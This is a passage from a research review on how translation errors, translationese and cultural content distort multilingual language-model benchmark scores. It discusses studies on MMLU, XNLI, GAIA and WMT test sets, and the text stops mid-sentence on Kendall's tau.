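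Quality estimation is least reliable in low-resource languages, where there are also fewer people to check translations. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) had professionals translate parts of XNLI, MMLU and MGSM into African languages, and then scored the translations with AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for African languages. Most sentences scored between 0.7 and 1 in about 13 languages, but the average was around 0.5 in Lingala, Twi and Wolof.

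The text used to train AfriCOMET's encoder did not include any of those three languages. AfriCOMET's developers had already found that its scores for Twi hardly followed human ratings, with a rank correlation of .06, where 0 means no relationship. The low scores therefore provide almost no evidence about the translators' work, and a high score in such a language would not have shown that a translation was good. Someone who trusted the low scores might have paid for new translations with little evidence that they were needed.

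For *AmharicStoryQA*, Azime, Angamo and colleagues (2026) had experienced annotators translate questions about Ethiopian folktales into Amharic. The team then used a similar program, SSA-COMET, to flag every translation that scored below .65. Many of the flagged translations turned out to be fine, but the team also found and corrected a few real errors. The program was therefore worth using to choose what to reread, despite the false alarms. This check covered only low-scoring translations, so it doesn't show how many errors the program missed.

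### From faults to scores

Listing a test's faults does not show how much they lower a score. Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws they found affected models' rankings, and *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* does not measure that effect for EU20.

Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025), in *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, read recent test sets in French and Telugu, corrected the faults they found, and ran several models on the old and new versions. Some results differed by almost 10% in both languages, although Telugu has far less digital text than French. They recommend that developers revisit test sets and publish corrected ones as new versions. The comparison shows that faults can change results substantially, but not how much of the change comes from translation errors rather than other faults.

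Faults other than translation errors can be common even in tests that were never translated. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit that found faults in MILU, a test of Indian cultural knowledge built from existing online questions. In a second test, IndicIFEval, the errors were in the software that checks whether a model has followed its instructions. Cleaning changed accuracy most in the languages with the most faults.

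Plaza and colleagues had tried a method that required less reading in 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best models. They translated 1,194 MMLU questions from three subjects into Spanish, once with Azure Translator and once with ChatGPT, and read only the questions that GPT-4 got right in English and wrong in Spanish. The Azure version had 69 of these. Two experts checked each one and found translation problems in 59. After they corrected the Spanish, GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 right, which would add 2.8 points to its score on the whole set. ChatGPT's translations were better. That version had 57 such questions, of which 25 had translation problems, and GPT-4 got about a quarter of the 57 right after corrections.

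The 59 bad translations found among 69 failed questions do not establish the error rate for the whole Azure version, or that translation caused all 59 failures. The experts did not read the questions that GPT-4 had answered correctly in Spanish, where translation problems might have been nearly as common. GPT-4 also got 21 questions wrong in English and right in the Azure version, so its answers sometimes changed for reasons other than a bad translation. Some of the 34 questions it answered correctly after the Spanish was fixed may also have come right by chance. Plaza and colleagues mention this possibility, but they retested only corrected questions, so they could not tell how many GPT-4 would have got right on a second attempt at the faulty Spanish.

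## Comparing scores on the same questions in different translations

Plaza and colleagues' experts did not read the items that models answered correctly, but researchers also need those items to measure how often a bad translation makes a model fail. Researchers can compare models' scores on items with and without translation errors, or give models the same questions in two translations of different quality.

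### Items with and without a marked error

Thellmann and colleagues took the first approach with 651 items from EU20's translations of MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, counting a question in Danish and the same question in French as two items. They left out HellaSwag because of its deliberately odd endings, and TruthfulQA because the saved results didn't reliably show which answers were correct. Eight open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions in English and in translation. This gave 4,993 answers to translated questions rather than the full 5,208 (651 × 8), apparently because one model had no GSM8K results.

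The models answered correctly 73% of the time in English and 59% of the time in translation. Errors may explain part of that 14-point gap, but a simple comparison of faulty and sound translations would not show how much, because the faulty items may be harder anyway. The team therefore used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much one factor changes the chance of a correct answer while other factors stay the same:

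chance of a correct answer = σ(*b*₁*T* + *b*₂*E* + *b*₃*S* + *C*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. *T* is 1 if a judge marked at least one error in the translation under the MQM scheme, and 0 if not. *E* is 1 if the same model solved the item in English. *S* is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a flaw in the English original. *C* adjusts for differences in difficulty between languages and tests, and in ability between models. The regression finds the values of *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ that best fit the answers.

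*E* is included because a model that fails a question in English will probably fail it in Danish too, however good the Danish is. *S* is included because a confusing English sentence can mislead both the translator and the model, and without this control the resulting errors would all be attributed to the translation.

The team ran the regression four times, each time using error marks from a different language model. With GPT-5.2's marks, an error multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.67. An item with an 80% chance of a correct answer would fall to about 73%, and one with a 50% chance to about 40%. Averaged over all the answers, an error was associated with a drop of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which model marked the errors. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points.

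All of these estimates are clearly below zero but imprecise. For GPT-5.2's marks, the average drop was 6.76 points (95% interval 3.1 to 10.6). Flaws in the English were associated with a further drop of about 3.5 points, although the interval for that included zero. Leaving *S* out of the equation changed the estimated effect of a translation error by at most half a point, so flaws in the English cannot explain much of that effect.

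GPT-5.2 marked an error in 63% of cases. Multiplying this share by 6.76 points gives the overall loss of about 4.3 points mentioned earlier, which is less than a third of the 14-point gap between English and the translations. For items solved in English, the same calculation gives 5.6 points.

Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict what each model would have scored if no translation had contained an error. With GPT-5.2's marks, the predicted gains were 2.1 to 2.5 points, and their intervals included zero. With Mistral-Large's marks, they were 3.6 to 4.6 points. Translation errors therefore probably lower scores by a few points, and most of the gap must have other causes, such as models' weaker command of the languages.

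The ranking of the models barely changed in this prediction (rank correlation above .999), but that was almost inevitable because all eight models share a single *b*₁.

The study is correlational, as Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody changed a translation to see what would happen. Some items may be hard both to translate and to answer in the target language. A passage full of legal terms might cause DeepL to make mistakes, and a model trained on few Danish legal texts might answer incorrectly even if the translation were perfect. This can happen even when the model solves the item in English, so the regression may overstate the effect of translation errors. But the judge models also missed many errors, so some of the translations counted as sound were faulty, which would make the estimated effect too small.

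### Human and machine versions of the same test

An experiment can avoid the first of these problems by keeping the questions fixed and changing only the translation. *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets* (Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis and colleagues, 2025) did this in Finnish with the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The machine version came from DeepL, which translated the answer options separately from the questions. The human version came from a translation company that specialises in Nordic languages. A native speaker found much of the first delivery to be poor, and the company revised the whole set. The experiment therefore compares DeepL with the revised human translation, not with the first delivery.

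The team tested seven models trained for Finnish. All of them scored higher on the human version, by an average of 3 points.

| Model | Human translation | Machine translation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | 41.4% | 36.9% | 4.5 |
| Poro 34B Chat | 39.7% | 39.1% | 0.6 |
| Viking 13B | 38.7% | 32.9% | 5.8 |
| Viking 7B | 36.3% | 32.6% | 3.7 |
| Ahma-7B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 3.1 |
| Ahma-3B | 32.4% | 30.7% | 1.7 |
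| Ahma-3B Instruct | 32.3% | 31.0% | 1.3 |

Unintelligible questions alone are unlikely to explain these differences. Viking 13B could still get 25% of them right by guessing, so its expected accuracy on each one would fall by less than 14 points. By the loss formula, about 42% of the test would have to be unintelligible to lower the model's score by 5.8 points.

The scoring method offers a better explanation. The software calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Awkward wording can make the right answer less probable even if a Finnish reader would understand it. For "The Moon is covered with many craters", the human translator wrote *Kuun pinnalla on paljon kraattereita* ("there are many craters on the Moon's surface"), while DeepL's version, *Kuu on monien kraatterien peitossa*,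 was closer to the English. Poro 34B Chat chose the right answer only in the human version.

Sometimes the machine translation's wording helped the model. In a question about chameleons, the human translator rendered "hunt for food" with *saalistaa*, the verb for predators. DeepL used *metsästää*, the more common verb for human hunting, and Poro 34B Chat got the question right only with DeepL's verb. In a geology question, the model recognised the everyday term for tectonic plates in the machine translation but not the more technical *litosfäärilaattojen* in the human one. Both terms are correct, so the human translation revealed a gap in the model's Finnish.

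Larger models still generally beat smaller ones in both versions, and Bijl de Vroe and colleagues conclude that machine translation is good enough for comparing Finnish models on short multiple-choice questions. They were surprised that base models scored higher on the human version, while chat models, which are base models with extra training in following instructions, scored higher on the machine version. They suggest that this training may have made the chat models' Finnish more like machine translation. Poro 34B Chat was trained partly on English instructions that Poro 34B had translated.

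However, the evidence for this reversal is thin. The two Ahma-3B models differ by about one question on the human version and about four on the machine version. Without the adjustment for length, Poro 34B Chat beats its base model on both versions, and the Ahma models still swap places between versions, but in the opposite direction. Neither translation is reliable enough for a buyer choosing between two models this similar.

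Post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, costs less than a full human translation. For *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated 500 random MMLU questions into Latvian with the MyMemory translation service, and a native speaker then corrected them. They kept both versions and could have measured how much post-editing improves scores, but they do not report separate scores for the unedited version.

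In one of their examples, an MMLU question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 "according to the children's nursery rhyme". The machine gave the four options in their dictionary forms, such as *zils* ("blue"), and an editor changed them to the case that the sentence requires, such as *zilu*. This fixed the grammar, but editing could not fix the question's reliance on an English rhyme that few Latvian children learn.

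Etori and colleagues report that machine translation errors remained in 6% of the questions after editing. Some of these questions had the same duplicated "Not wrong, Not wrong" option as in the Slovenian EU20. Such options belong to the MMLU subject Moral Scenarios, which supplied 31 of the 500 questions (6.2%), so one repeated phrase may account for most of the mistranslations. The team estimates that the mistranslations widened the score gap between English and Latvian by 2%.

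If that means 2 percentage points, it matters more for some models than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English and 88.8% in Latvian, so mistranslation could explain half of its gap. Mistral-Large scored 80.0% in English and 49.3% in Latvian, so correcting the phrase would barely change the conclusion that its Latvian was weak.

### Better automatic translation

Developers who cannot pay for editing might retranslate a test with newer software. Yukhymenko and colleagues tested four small open models (two versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B) on their new translations and on existing ones. They report that the models scored higher on the new translations, by an average of 3.42 points on Winogrande, 2.35 on ARC, 1.63 on HellaSwag and 0.94 on MMLU.

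Those averages combine two kinds of comparison. Most of the older translations were largely automatic, from Okapi, MuBench or Global MMLU. The team also had an older Bulgarian set that it had made with the help of professional translators. Separating the two changes the picture:

| Test | Change from older, mostly automatic translations | Change from Bulgarian set made with professionals |
|---|---|---|
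| Winogrande | +4.2 points (eight languages) | −2.5 points |
| ARC | +2.3 (Ukrainian, Romanian, Slovak) | +2.5 |
| HellaSwag | +1.9 (Ukrainian, Romanian) | +1.7 |
| MMLU | +1.3 (five languages) | −0.8 |

The new method clearly improves on older automatic translations, but not on professional ones. Yukhymenko and colleagues accept that people are still needed for the best results in some languages and tests, such as the Bulgarian Winogrande.

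Winogrande also shows that bad translation can make a test useless. Each question has two options, so guessing gets about 50% right. On MuBench's versions in eight languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 49.5% and 52.1%, which would suggest it had almost no common sense in any of them. On the new versions, it scored between 52.7% and 61.6%.

Yukhymenko and colleagues treat higher scores as evidence of better translation, but scores also rise when a translation gives away the answer. Their repairs included removing such clues. In the Ukrainian question about the bed and the blanket, for example, the verb ending had given away the answer, so they printed all the possible endings in brackets. Removing clues should lower scores while clearer wording should raise them, and the averages show only the net effect.

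Evidence that doesn't depend on test scores is therefore useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the new Ukrainian translation of MMLU with Global MMLU's older one. It rated the new translation better on 8,750 questions and the older one better on 2,016, with 3,276 ties. Gemini may be biased towards text written by a language model, though a different developer's model, GPT-4o-mini, produced the new translation.

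### When a mistranslation makes a task impossible

A model can often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question even when the translation is bad. This is much harder on tasks for agents, which are models that work through several steps with tools such as web search. In GAIA, an English test of this kind, an agent has to find the answer to each question and give it in a set format. The scoring software compares that answer with the key, ignoring only details such as spaces and capital letters.

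*GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) examined an earlier machine translation of 165 GAIA tasks into five languages. One task asks for a three-letter Olympic country code, and the correct answer is CUB, for Cuba. In the Arabic version, the answer key had become the Arabic word for a lion cub, so an agent that found the right country and followed the instructions would be marked wrong.

Leaving an answer in English can be just as harmful. A German chess player writes a rook's move as *Td5*, from *Turm*, so an answer key that still has the English *Rd5* marks a correct German answer wrong. In another error, a task meant to be in German came out in Italian, with the answer included in the question.

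Bilingual linguists corrected the tasks, and the team ran three leading models on both versions. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after the corrections, except in the last column, which gives the share of words the linguists edited.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Words edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 → 47.3 | 34.6 → 52.1 | 32.1 → 49.1 | 25% |
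| German | 47.3 → 63.6 | 49.7 → 66.7 | 49.7 → 66.7 | 30% |
| Hindi | 34.6 → 60.0 | 38.2 → 63.6 | 29.7 → 62.4 | 55% |
| Korean | 33.3 → 62.4 | 34.6 → 64.8 | 33.3 → 58.8 | 37% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 47.3 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 65.5 | 49.1 → 63.0 | 25% |
| English original | 66.7 | 73.9 | 79.4 | |

The gains range from 10.9 to 32.7 points, far more than in the multiple-choice studies. With only 165 tasks, each score has a standard error of almost 4 points, but chance cannot explain gains in all fifteen comparisons. GPT-5.4's German score came within 3.1 points of its English score, while Claude Opus 4.6's Arabic score remained 30.3 points below its English score.

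The linguists also adapted tasks to local life, so repaired translations are not the only reason for the gains. They changed a question about returning bottles on an American road trip to use Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. The team wanted each task to stay as difficult as the original, and some edits made tasks harder. One English riddle contains a sentence written backwards. The machine had translated it as a normal Korean sentence, which the linguists reversed. But local content may have made other tasks easier. The largest gains were in Hindi and Korean, where the linguists changed the most words, and the Hindi versions differ so much that they are almost separate tests. The researchers work for LILT, a translation company with an interest in showing that human review is worthwhile.

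To find out which faults mattered most, Kim and colleagues counted how often Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed, in either direction, after linguists corrected each kind of fault. It changed in 67.9% of tasks where the question and answer key had not matched, and in 40.6% of tasks with unnatural wording. Many tasks had several faults, and an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so better wording alone did not necessarily change 40.6% of the results. Still, the comparison suggests that a team with little money should check the answer keys first.

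The corrections also changed some rankings. In Hindi, Claude Opus 4.6 was 4.9 points behind GPT-5.4 before the corrections and 2.4 points ahead afterwards. In Portuguese, Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that bad translation lowers every model's score by the same amount.

### Damaged items and missing languages

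Most of these studies suggest that bad translation makes models look worse than they are. Thellmann and colleagues, however, cite an earlier study as evidence that machine-translated tests may overestimate models, especially in low-resource languages. That study did find an overestimate, but its main finding was about which languages developers test, not how translation damages the questions.

In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024), Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues used NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages, to extend four existing tests to as many as 198 languages. Each test had been available in 7 to 15 languages. One was XNLI. In the others, the model being tested decides whether two sentences mean the same, which of two statements fits a situation, or which ending fits a short story.

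They first compared models' scores on the human and machine translations and found negligible differences. They then used the machine translations to check whether the languages in the original tests were typical. Those with plenty of training text mostly were. For low-resource languages, the original selection overestimated the models' ability by up to 7%, because the few that developers had chosen to test were ones in which the models did unusually well.

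In 2024, the same four researchers had called machine translation a reliable alternative to human translation, but in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) they concluded that it is not yet fully reliable for evaluation. They again found that testing on current selections of languages overestimates performance in low-resource languages.

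Both kinds of distortion can affect the same score. Etori and colleagues' questions also exist in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya that no earlier benchmark covered. GPT-4o scored 75.6% in Latvian and 53.2% in Giriama. If mistranslations lowered its Latvian score by about 2 points, then 75.6% slightly understates its ability in Latvian. But the team classes both languages as low-resource, and 75.6% is much too high as an estimate of GPT-4o's ability in low-resource languages, because its average across the two is 64.4%.

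The two effects are harder to separate in languages that nobody has tested before. Choenni and colleagues could compare human and machine translations only in languages that already had human-translated tests. In the others, NLLB's translations may well be worse, so errors in the translated questions could account for part of the 7%. The team checked NLLB against 100 human-translated sentences in each language, but its measure counts shared words and letters, so a sentence missing its "not" would still score well. The Giriama score is uncertain for a similar reason. Native speakers translated those questions, but Giriama has no established words for many technical terms, and the team did not measure how well different translators agreed.

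Choenni and colleagues found negligible differences, but the differences may be larger on other tests. In two of their four tests, the answer is a label such as "contradiction", so there is no answer to translate. In GAIA, by contrast, a single mistranslated word in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Translation errors and missing languages need different remedies. Correcting the Latvian questions would give a more accurate score for Latvian, but it would not show how well a model handles Giriama. Adding Giriama would test more of a model's range, but unless somebody checks the new questions, people using the test cannot tell a weak model from a bad translation.

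## Experiments on text that is correctly translated but still different

Even if a team corrected every error in a translated test, its questions would still tend to differ from questions that people first wrote in the language. Linguists attribute four main traits to this translationese. The traits are statistical tendencies, so a sentence can be perfectly good and still contribute to the pattern. The examples here are invented:

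- Simplification: translations use a smaller range of words. The people in an English novel might trudge, stroll and stride, while in the Spanish translation they all *caminan* ("walk").
- Normalisation: translators make unusual text more conventional. A forum post that reads "Tried it. Nope." might become *Lo probé, pero no funcionó* ("I tried it, but it didn't work").
- Explicitation: translations spell out what the original left to the reader. "It rained. We stayed in" might become *Como llovía, nos quedamos en casa* ("As it was raining, we stayed at home").
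- Interference: features of the source language carry over. English sentences need a subject and Spanish ones often don't, so Spanish translated from English may contain *ella* ("she") more often than other Spanish does.

The evidence for individual traits is uneven. Explicitation, for instance, should make translated sentences longer. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared sentence lengths in news articles and found that sentences translated from English were longer than original ones in every language measured except Latvian. In English, sentences translated from Chinese and Latvian were longer than original ones, but those from all the other languages were shorter. Together, though, the traits make translated text recognizable. Simple programs can reliably tell it from original text and can even identify the source language, according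 to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026).

### Tests of machine translation

The best-documented effects of translationese on test results come from tests of translation software. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which systems translate texts such as news articles. From 2014 to 2018, according to *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019), half of the sentence pairs in each test were first written in one language and half in the other. The 2017 Chinese–English test had 1,000 sentences first written in Chinese and 1,001 first written in English. The organisers could use the same pairs in both directions, which halved the cost. But this meant that half the Chinese text given to a Chinese-to-English system had itself been translated from English.

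Chinese text that began as English is easier to translate into English because simplification and explicitation have already removed some rare words and ambiguities. Interference probably helps too. In the earlier example about plants, *Una planta toma la mayor parte de su agua a través de sus raíces* follows its English original, so a word-for-word translation gives good English: "A plant takes the greater part of its water through its roots". The schoolbook version, *Las plantas absorben el agua por las raíces*, translates word for word as "The plants absorb the water by the roots", so the software has to remove articles and change the preposition to produce natural English.

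Zhang and Toral (2019) used results from 2016 to 2018 in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*. They split the tests for 17 translation directions into source sentences originally written in the source language and source sentences that were themselves translations. Human raters had scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it expressed the meaning of a reference translation. The top score was higher on the translated source sentences in nearly every case.

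| Direction and year | Top score, whole test | Original source sentences | Translated source sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Turkish, 2017 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| English to Latvian, 2017 | 54.4 | 43.2 | 66.1 |
| German to English, 2018 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| Russian to English, 2018 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The inflation was largest where translation was worst, and was not clearly linked to how closely related the two languages were. Published scores were therefore probably most misleading for languages with little digital text.

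Graham and colleagues found the same inflation when they averaged over all the systems that entered in 2017 and 2018. The gap between the two halves ranged from 1.65 points for Russian to English to 18.04 points for English to Latvian. It favored the same half in all 16 translation directions they studied, so harder news stories in the original half are an unlikely explanation, though they could explain the gap in any one test because the halves contain different sentences.

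The two teams differ more about rankings. Zhang and Toral emphasise that the systems' order changed when they dropped the translated half. In Russian to English in 2016, a rule-based system from the company PROMT rose from fifth place to a tie for first. Graham and colleagues found that human scores usually put the systems in a similar order on either half, with a few exceptions such as Turkish to English in 2018. They were more worried about BLEU, an automatic score based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. In the same Turkish contest, the systems' BLEU scores on the two halves correlated at only .106.

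Much of the disagreement about human rankings comes from how the teams counted changes in order. In English to Finnish in 2018, about 35% of the pairs of systems changed order, judging by Zhang and Toral's figures. But nearly all of those pairs were systems with no significant difference between them. When Zhang and Toral treated such systems as tied, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of .968.

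Translated source text also contributed to a well-known claim that did not hold up. In 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. Graham and colleagues split the published ratings by each sentence's original language. On sentences first written in English, the system scored 73.8 and the human translators scored 70.0. On sentences first written in Chinese, the system scored 64.3 and the human translators scored 67.1. Each half contained only about 90 different sentences.

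Two other teams had already disputed the claim, but they used few raters, who often disagreed. Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with around 900 sentences, all originally written in Chinese and shown in context. The human translations scored 80.3 and the system's scored 76.5, a statistically significant difference. When the raters scored whole documents instead, the human translations led by 78.9 to 76.0. This difference was not significant with only about 110 documents, and a test that small can easily make a worse system look equal to human translators.

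Graham and colleagues recommended that future tests leave out source text that is itself a translation, and WMT soon adopted this policy. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) describe using authentic source text as a critical principle for building test sets, and trace the principle to the 2019 competition. WMT's documents now come from authentic news, social media, literature and speeches, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026). In 2025 the organisers also selected source texts for difficulty and used more complex ones (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025).

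Translated benchmarks for language models can't follow the same rule, because their questions are translations by definition.

### Word overlap in XNLI

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) showed with XNLI that translation can also make a test harder. Each XNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model answers "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Models trained on English pairs learn the shortcut of answering "entailment" when the two sentences share many words.

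XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. Given the invented pair "The children were playing in the yard" and "There were children in the yard", they might translate "yard" into Spanish as *patio* in one sentence and *jardín* in the other. Both are correct, but the sentences now share fewer words, so a model that relies on word overlap is more likely to answer "neutral".

Artetxe and colleagues tested this explanation by putting the same inconsistency into the training data. They used software to translate MultiNLI, a large set of English premise-hypothesis pairs, into Finnish and back into English. The software translated premises and hypotheses separately, so the wording within each pair became less consistent. They then trained separate copies of two models, RoBERTa (English only) and XLM-R (about 100 languages), on the original and the back-translated English, and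 averaged the results of five runs.

| Model and test | Trained on original English | Trained on back-translated English |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, XNLI machine-translated into English | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| XLM-R, XNLI in all 15 languages | 81.0% | 83.2% |
| XLM-R, English part of XNLI | 90.4% | 89.5% |
| XLM-R, new pairs written in Spanish | 81.0% | 80.8% |
| XLM-R, the new pairs in a human English translation | 77.5% | 78.8% |

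The back-translated training set was no larger than the original, so extra data cannot explain the gains. Familiarity with the tested languages cannot explain them either, because training XLM-R on a Finnish translation of the same pairs raised its XNLI average to 83.4%, and XNLI does not test Finnish.

The last two rows of the table come from a test that the team made for this purpose. Native speakers wrote hypotheses for premises from Spanish websites, and professional translators translated the resulting 2,490 pairs into English. Training on back-translated data helped on the English translation but not on the original Spanish, so the benefit was specific to translated text.

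The models' answers also fit this explanation. Each of the three labels is correct for a third of the pairs. Outside English, XLM-R trained on original text answered "entailment" only 27% of the time and "neutral" 38% of the time. After back-translated training, both figures were about 33%. Adjusting the models trained on original English to give each label a third of the time was enough to produce nearly two-thirds of the gain from back-translation. The adjustment requires knowing the correct proportions in advance, so it is useful for diagnosis but would not be a fair way to score a model.

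Part of the model's apparent weakness in other languages therefore came from translation. By the team's figures, XLM-R's average score in the other 14 languages was about 10 points below its English score when it was trained on original English, and about 7 points below when it was trained on back-translated text. The effect depends on how translators work. Back-translated training did not clearly improve XLM-R's scores in the target languages on two question-answering tests whose translators had seen each question together with the relevant text.

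Artetxe and colleagues recommend that English and the other languages get test sets of the same kind, and they offer three ways to do this:

1. Write original questions in every language. This avoids translation altogether, but the questions are then no longer the same across languages.
2. Write the questions in a language other than English and translate them into English and the rest. English then loses its special status as the only untranslated version.
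3. If the questions have to start in English, translate whole documents at once, so that the wording stays consistent. Yukhymenko and colleagues' advice to translate a question and its options together follows the same reasoning.

### Whether the flaw was already in the English

Artetxe and colleagues had doubts about calling the loss of overlap a translation artefact. Researchers usually regard the overlap as a defect of the English data because it lets a model find the answer without understanding either sentence. Translation may therefore have improved the test by breaking up the overlap. If so, XLM-R's 90.4% in English was too high, and its scores in other languages were more accurate.

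They also ran the models on English tests of particular skills and distractions, with inconclusive results. Training on back-translated text instead of original English raised RoBERTa's score from 64.9% to 80.6% on pairs with misleading word overlap. But it lowered the score from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on recognising opposites, and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning. Word overlap misled the model less often, but the model had also lost some real ability, possibly because back-translation had garbled the details that those skills depend on.

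Shortcuts can remain in a dataset after translation. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) studied HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MultiNLI. They trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, and it got 57.8% right, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Earlier research had found similar clues in the hypotheses of English datasets, including MultiNLI. The same method scored 42.4% on a test they built from Hebrew sources. However, they designed that test to exclude kinds of sentences that gave the answer away, so the lower score does not show that text originally written in Hebrew is generally free of such clues.

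### Tests on current models

Few experiments have tested whether translationese still affects language models, and most of those don't separate its effects from those of translation errors. The XNLI results may not apply to current models, which can answer from an instruction alone, whereas RoBERTa and XLM-R learned the task, along with shortcuts, from labelled pairs. The question is still relevant with newer translation software. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found that leading language models produced many unnatural translations between English and Chinese and between German and English.

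In the most direct test, Lin, Liu and Li (2026, *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*) had a DeepSeek model rewrite about 120 questions from the Chinese part of MMMLU in more natural Chinese without changing the content or the answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, scored an average of 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.1. Two people checked 50 of the rewrites, and on the 46 that both accepted, the gain was only 0.9 points. If the translated style has an effect here, it is probably small, and it lowers scores instead of inflating them.

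Lin and colleagues put more weight on a contrast between two groups of questions. Scores rose by 10.3 points on questions they classed as having a lot of English residue and fell by 1.5 points on those they classed as having little. But they sorted the questions by how models had answered them, not by their wording. A question counted as high-residue if three OpenAI models had all got it right in English and at least one had got it wrong in Chinese, and as low-residue if all three had got it right in both languages. A model that got a question wrong once may well get it right the next time, whatever the wording, but scores can't improve on questions that every model already got right. Chance alone would therefore produce a contrast in this direction. A more convincing experiment would have people rewrite the questions and sort them by style before any model had answered.

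Translationese could also favour one model over another. Kreutzer and colleagues took prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and had software translate them into another language and back. GPT-4o then compared answers from two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the original prompts, Aya's win rate was 0.18 higher than Gemma's. Its lead grew by an average of 0.02 when Google Translate did the translation, and by 0.14 when Aya Expanse 32B, a larger model from the same family, did it. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that Aya handles translated prompts better because its training data included such text. Translating twice also introduces errors, though, so the larger lead may not be due to style. The same problem affects *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026), in which models did worse on texts that software had translated into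 English and back.

Researchers generally find the traits of translationese stronger in machine translations than in human ones, so if these traits mattered much, models might score differently on the two. Two recent comparisons found little difference. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), two models answered questions from PISA, the international school assessment, at least as accurately in machine translation as in human translation. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested models on TruthfulQA in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and average scores on the two kinds of translation differed by at most one point in each language.

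About 100 answers in each TruthfulQA experiment got a different verdict in the two versions, and often a single synonym was enough to turn a truthful answer into an untruthful one. This happened about equally in both directions, so the changes cancelled out in the averages. Because both versions of each test are translations, neither comparison could detect an effect that all translated text has in common.

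## Comparing translated tests with tests written in the language

A flawless Swedish translation of MMLU would still have questions on American rather than Swedish law. To find out how much this matters, researchers have sorted the questions in translated tests by how much they depend on culture. They have also compared the same models' results on translated and native benchmarks.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

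Singh and colleagues recruited 200 annotators, some paid and some volunteers, to read 2,850 English MMLU questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. At least three people judged each question. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators thought a correct answer needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the 2,850 questions, 792 (28%) met this definition.

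Of the questions among the 792 that needed knowledge of a single region, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Of those that needed knowledge of a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian and 1.1% about African.

In the sample, 68% of humanities questions were sensitive, compared with 5% of medical questions and about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. All the sampled questions in Moral Scenarios and World Religions had some cultural or regional content.

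The share in the full test may well be higher than 28%, because the sample gives every subject the same weight even though the subjects differ in size. Moral Scenarios made up less than 2% of this sample, but 6.2% of the 500 questions that Etori and colleagues drew at random for their Latvian test.

### Whether sensitive questions change the ranking

Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language on all 2,850 questions, then on only the sensitive ones and only the neutral ones. Compared with the ranking on all the questions, on average 5.7 models changed position on the sensitive questions, by a total of 7.3 places, and 3.4 models changed position on the neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places. They conclude that cultural content significantly affects rankings, and recommend that developers report scores on sensitive and neutral questions separately.

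Some of this difference would probably appear even if culture had no effect. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. Scores on the sensitive questions are also noisier because there are fewer of them. Because most sensitive questions come from the humanities and social sciences, a model that is good at those subjects will rank higher on them regardless of what it knows about America.

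The smaller "Lite" version of Global MMLU has 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions per language, so the two sets are the same size. Singh and colleagues report that results were still more volatile on the sensitive questions, though not in every language. In Hindi, the model SEA-LION v3 rose three places on the neutral questions and kept its rank on the sensitive ones.

A newer study compared equal numbers of both kinds and found almost no difference. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, ranked 29 models on about 740 sensitive and 740 neutral MMLU questions in English and in machine translations into five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

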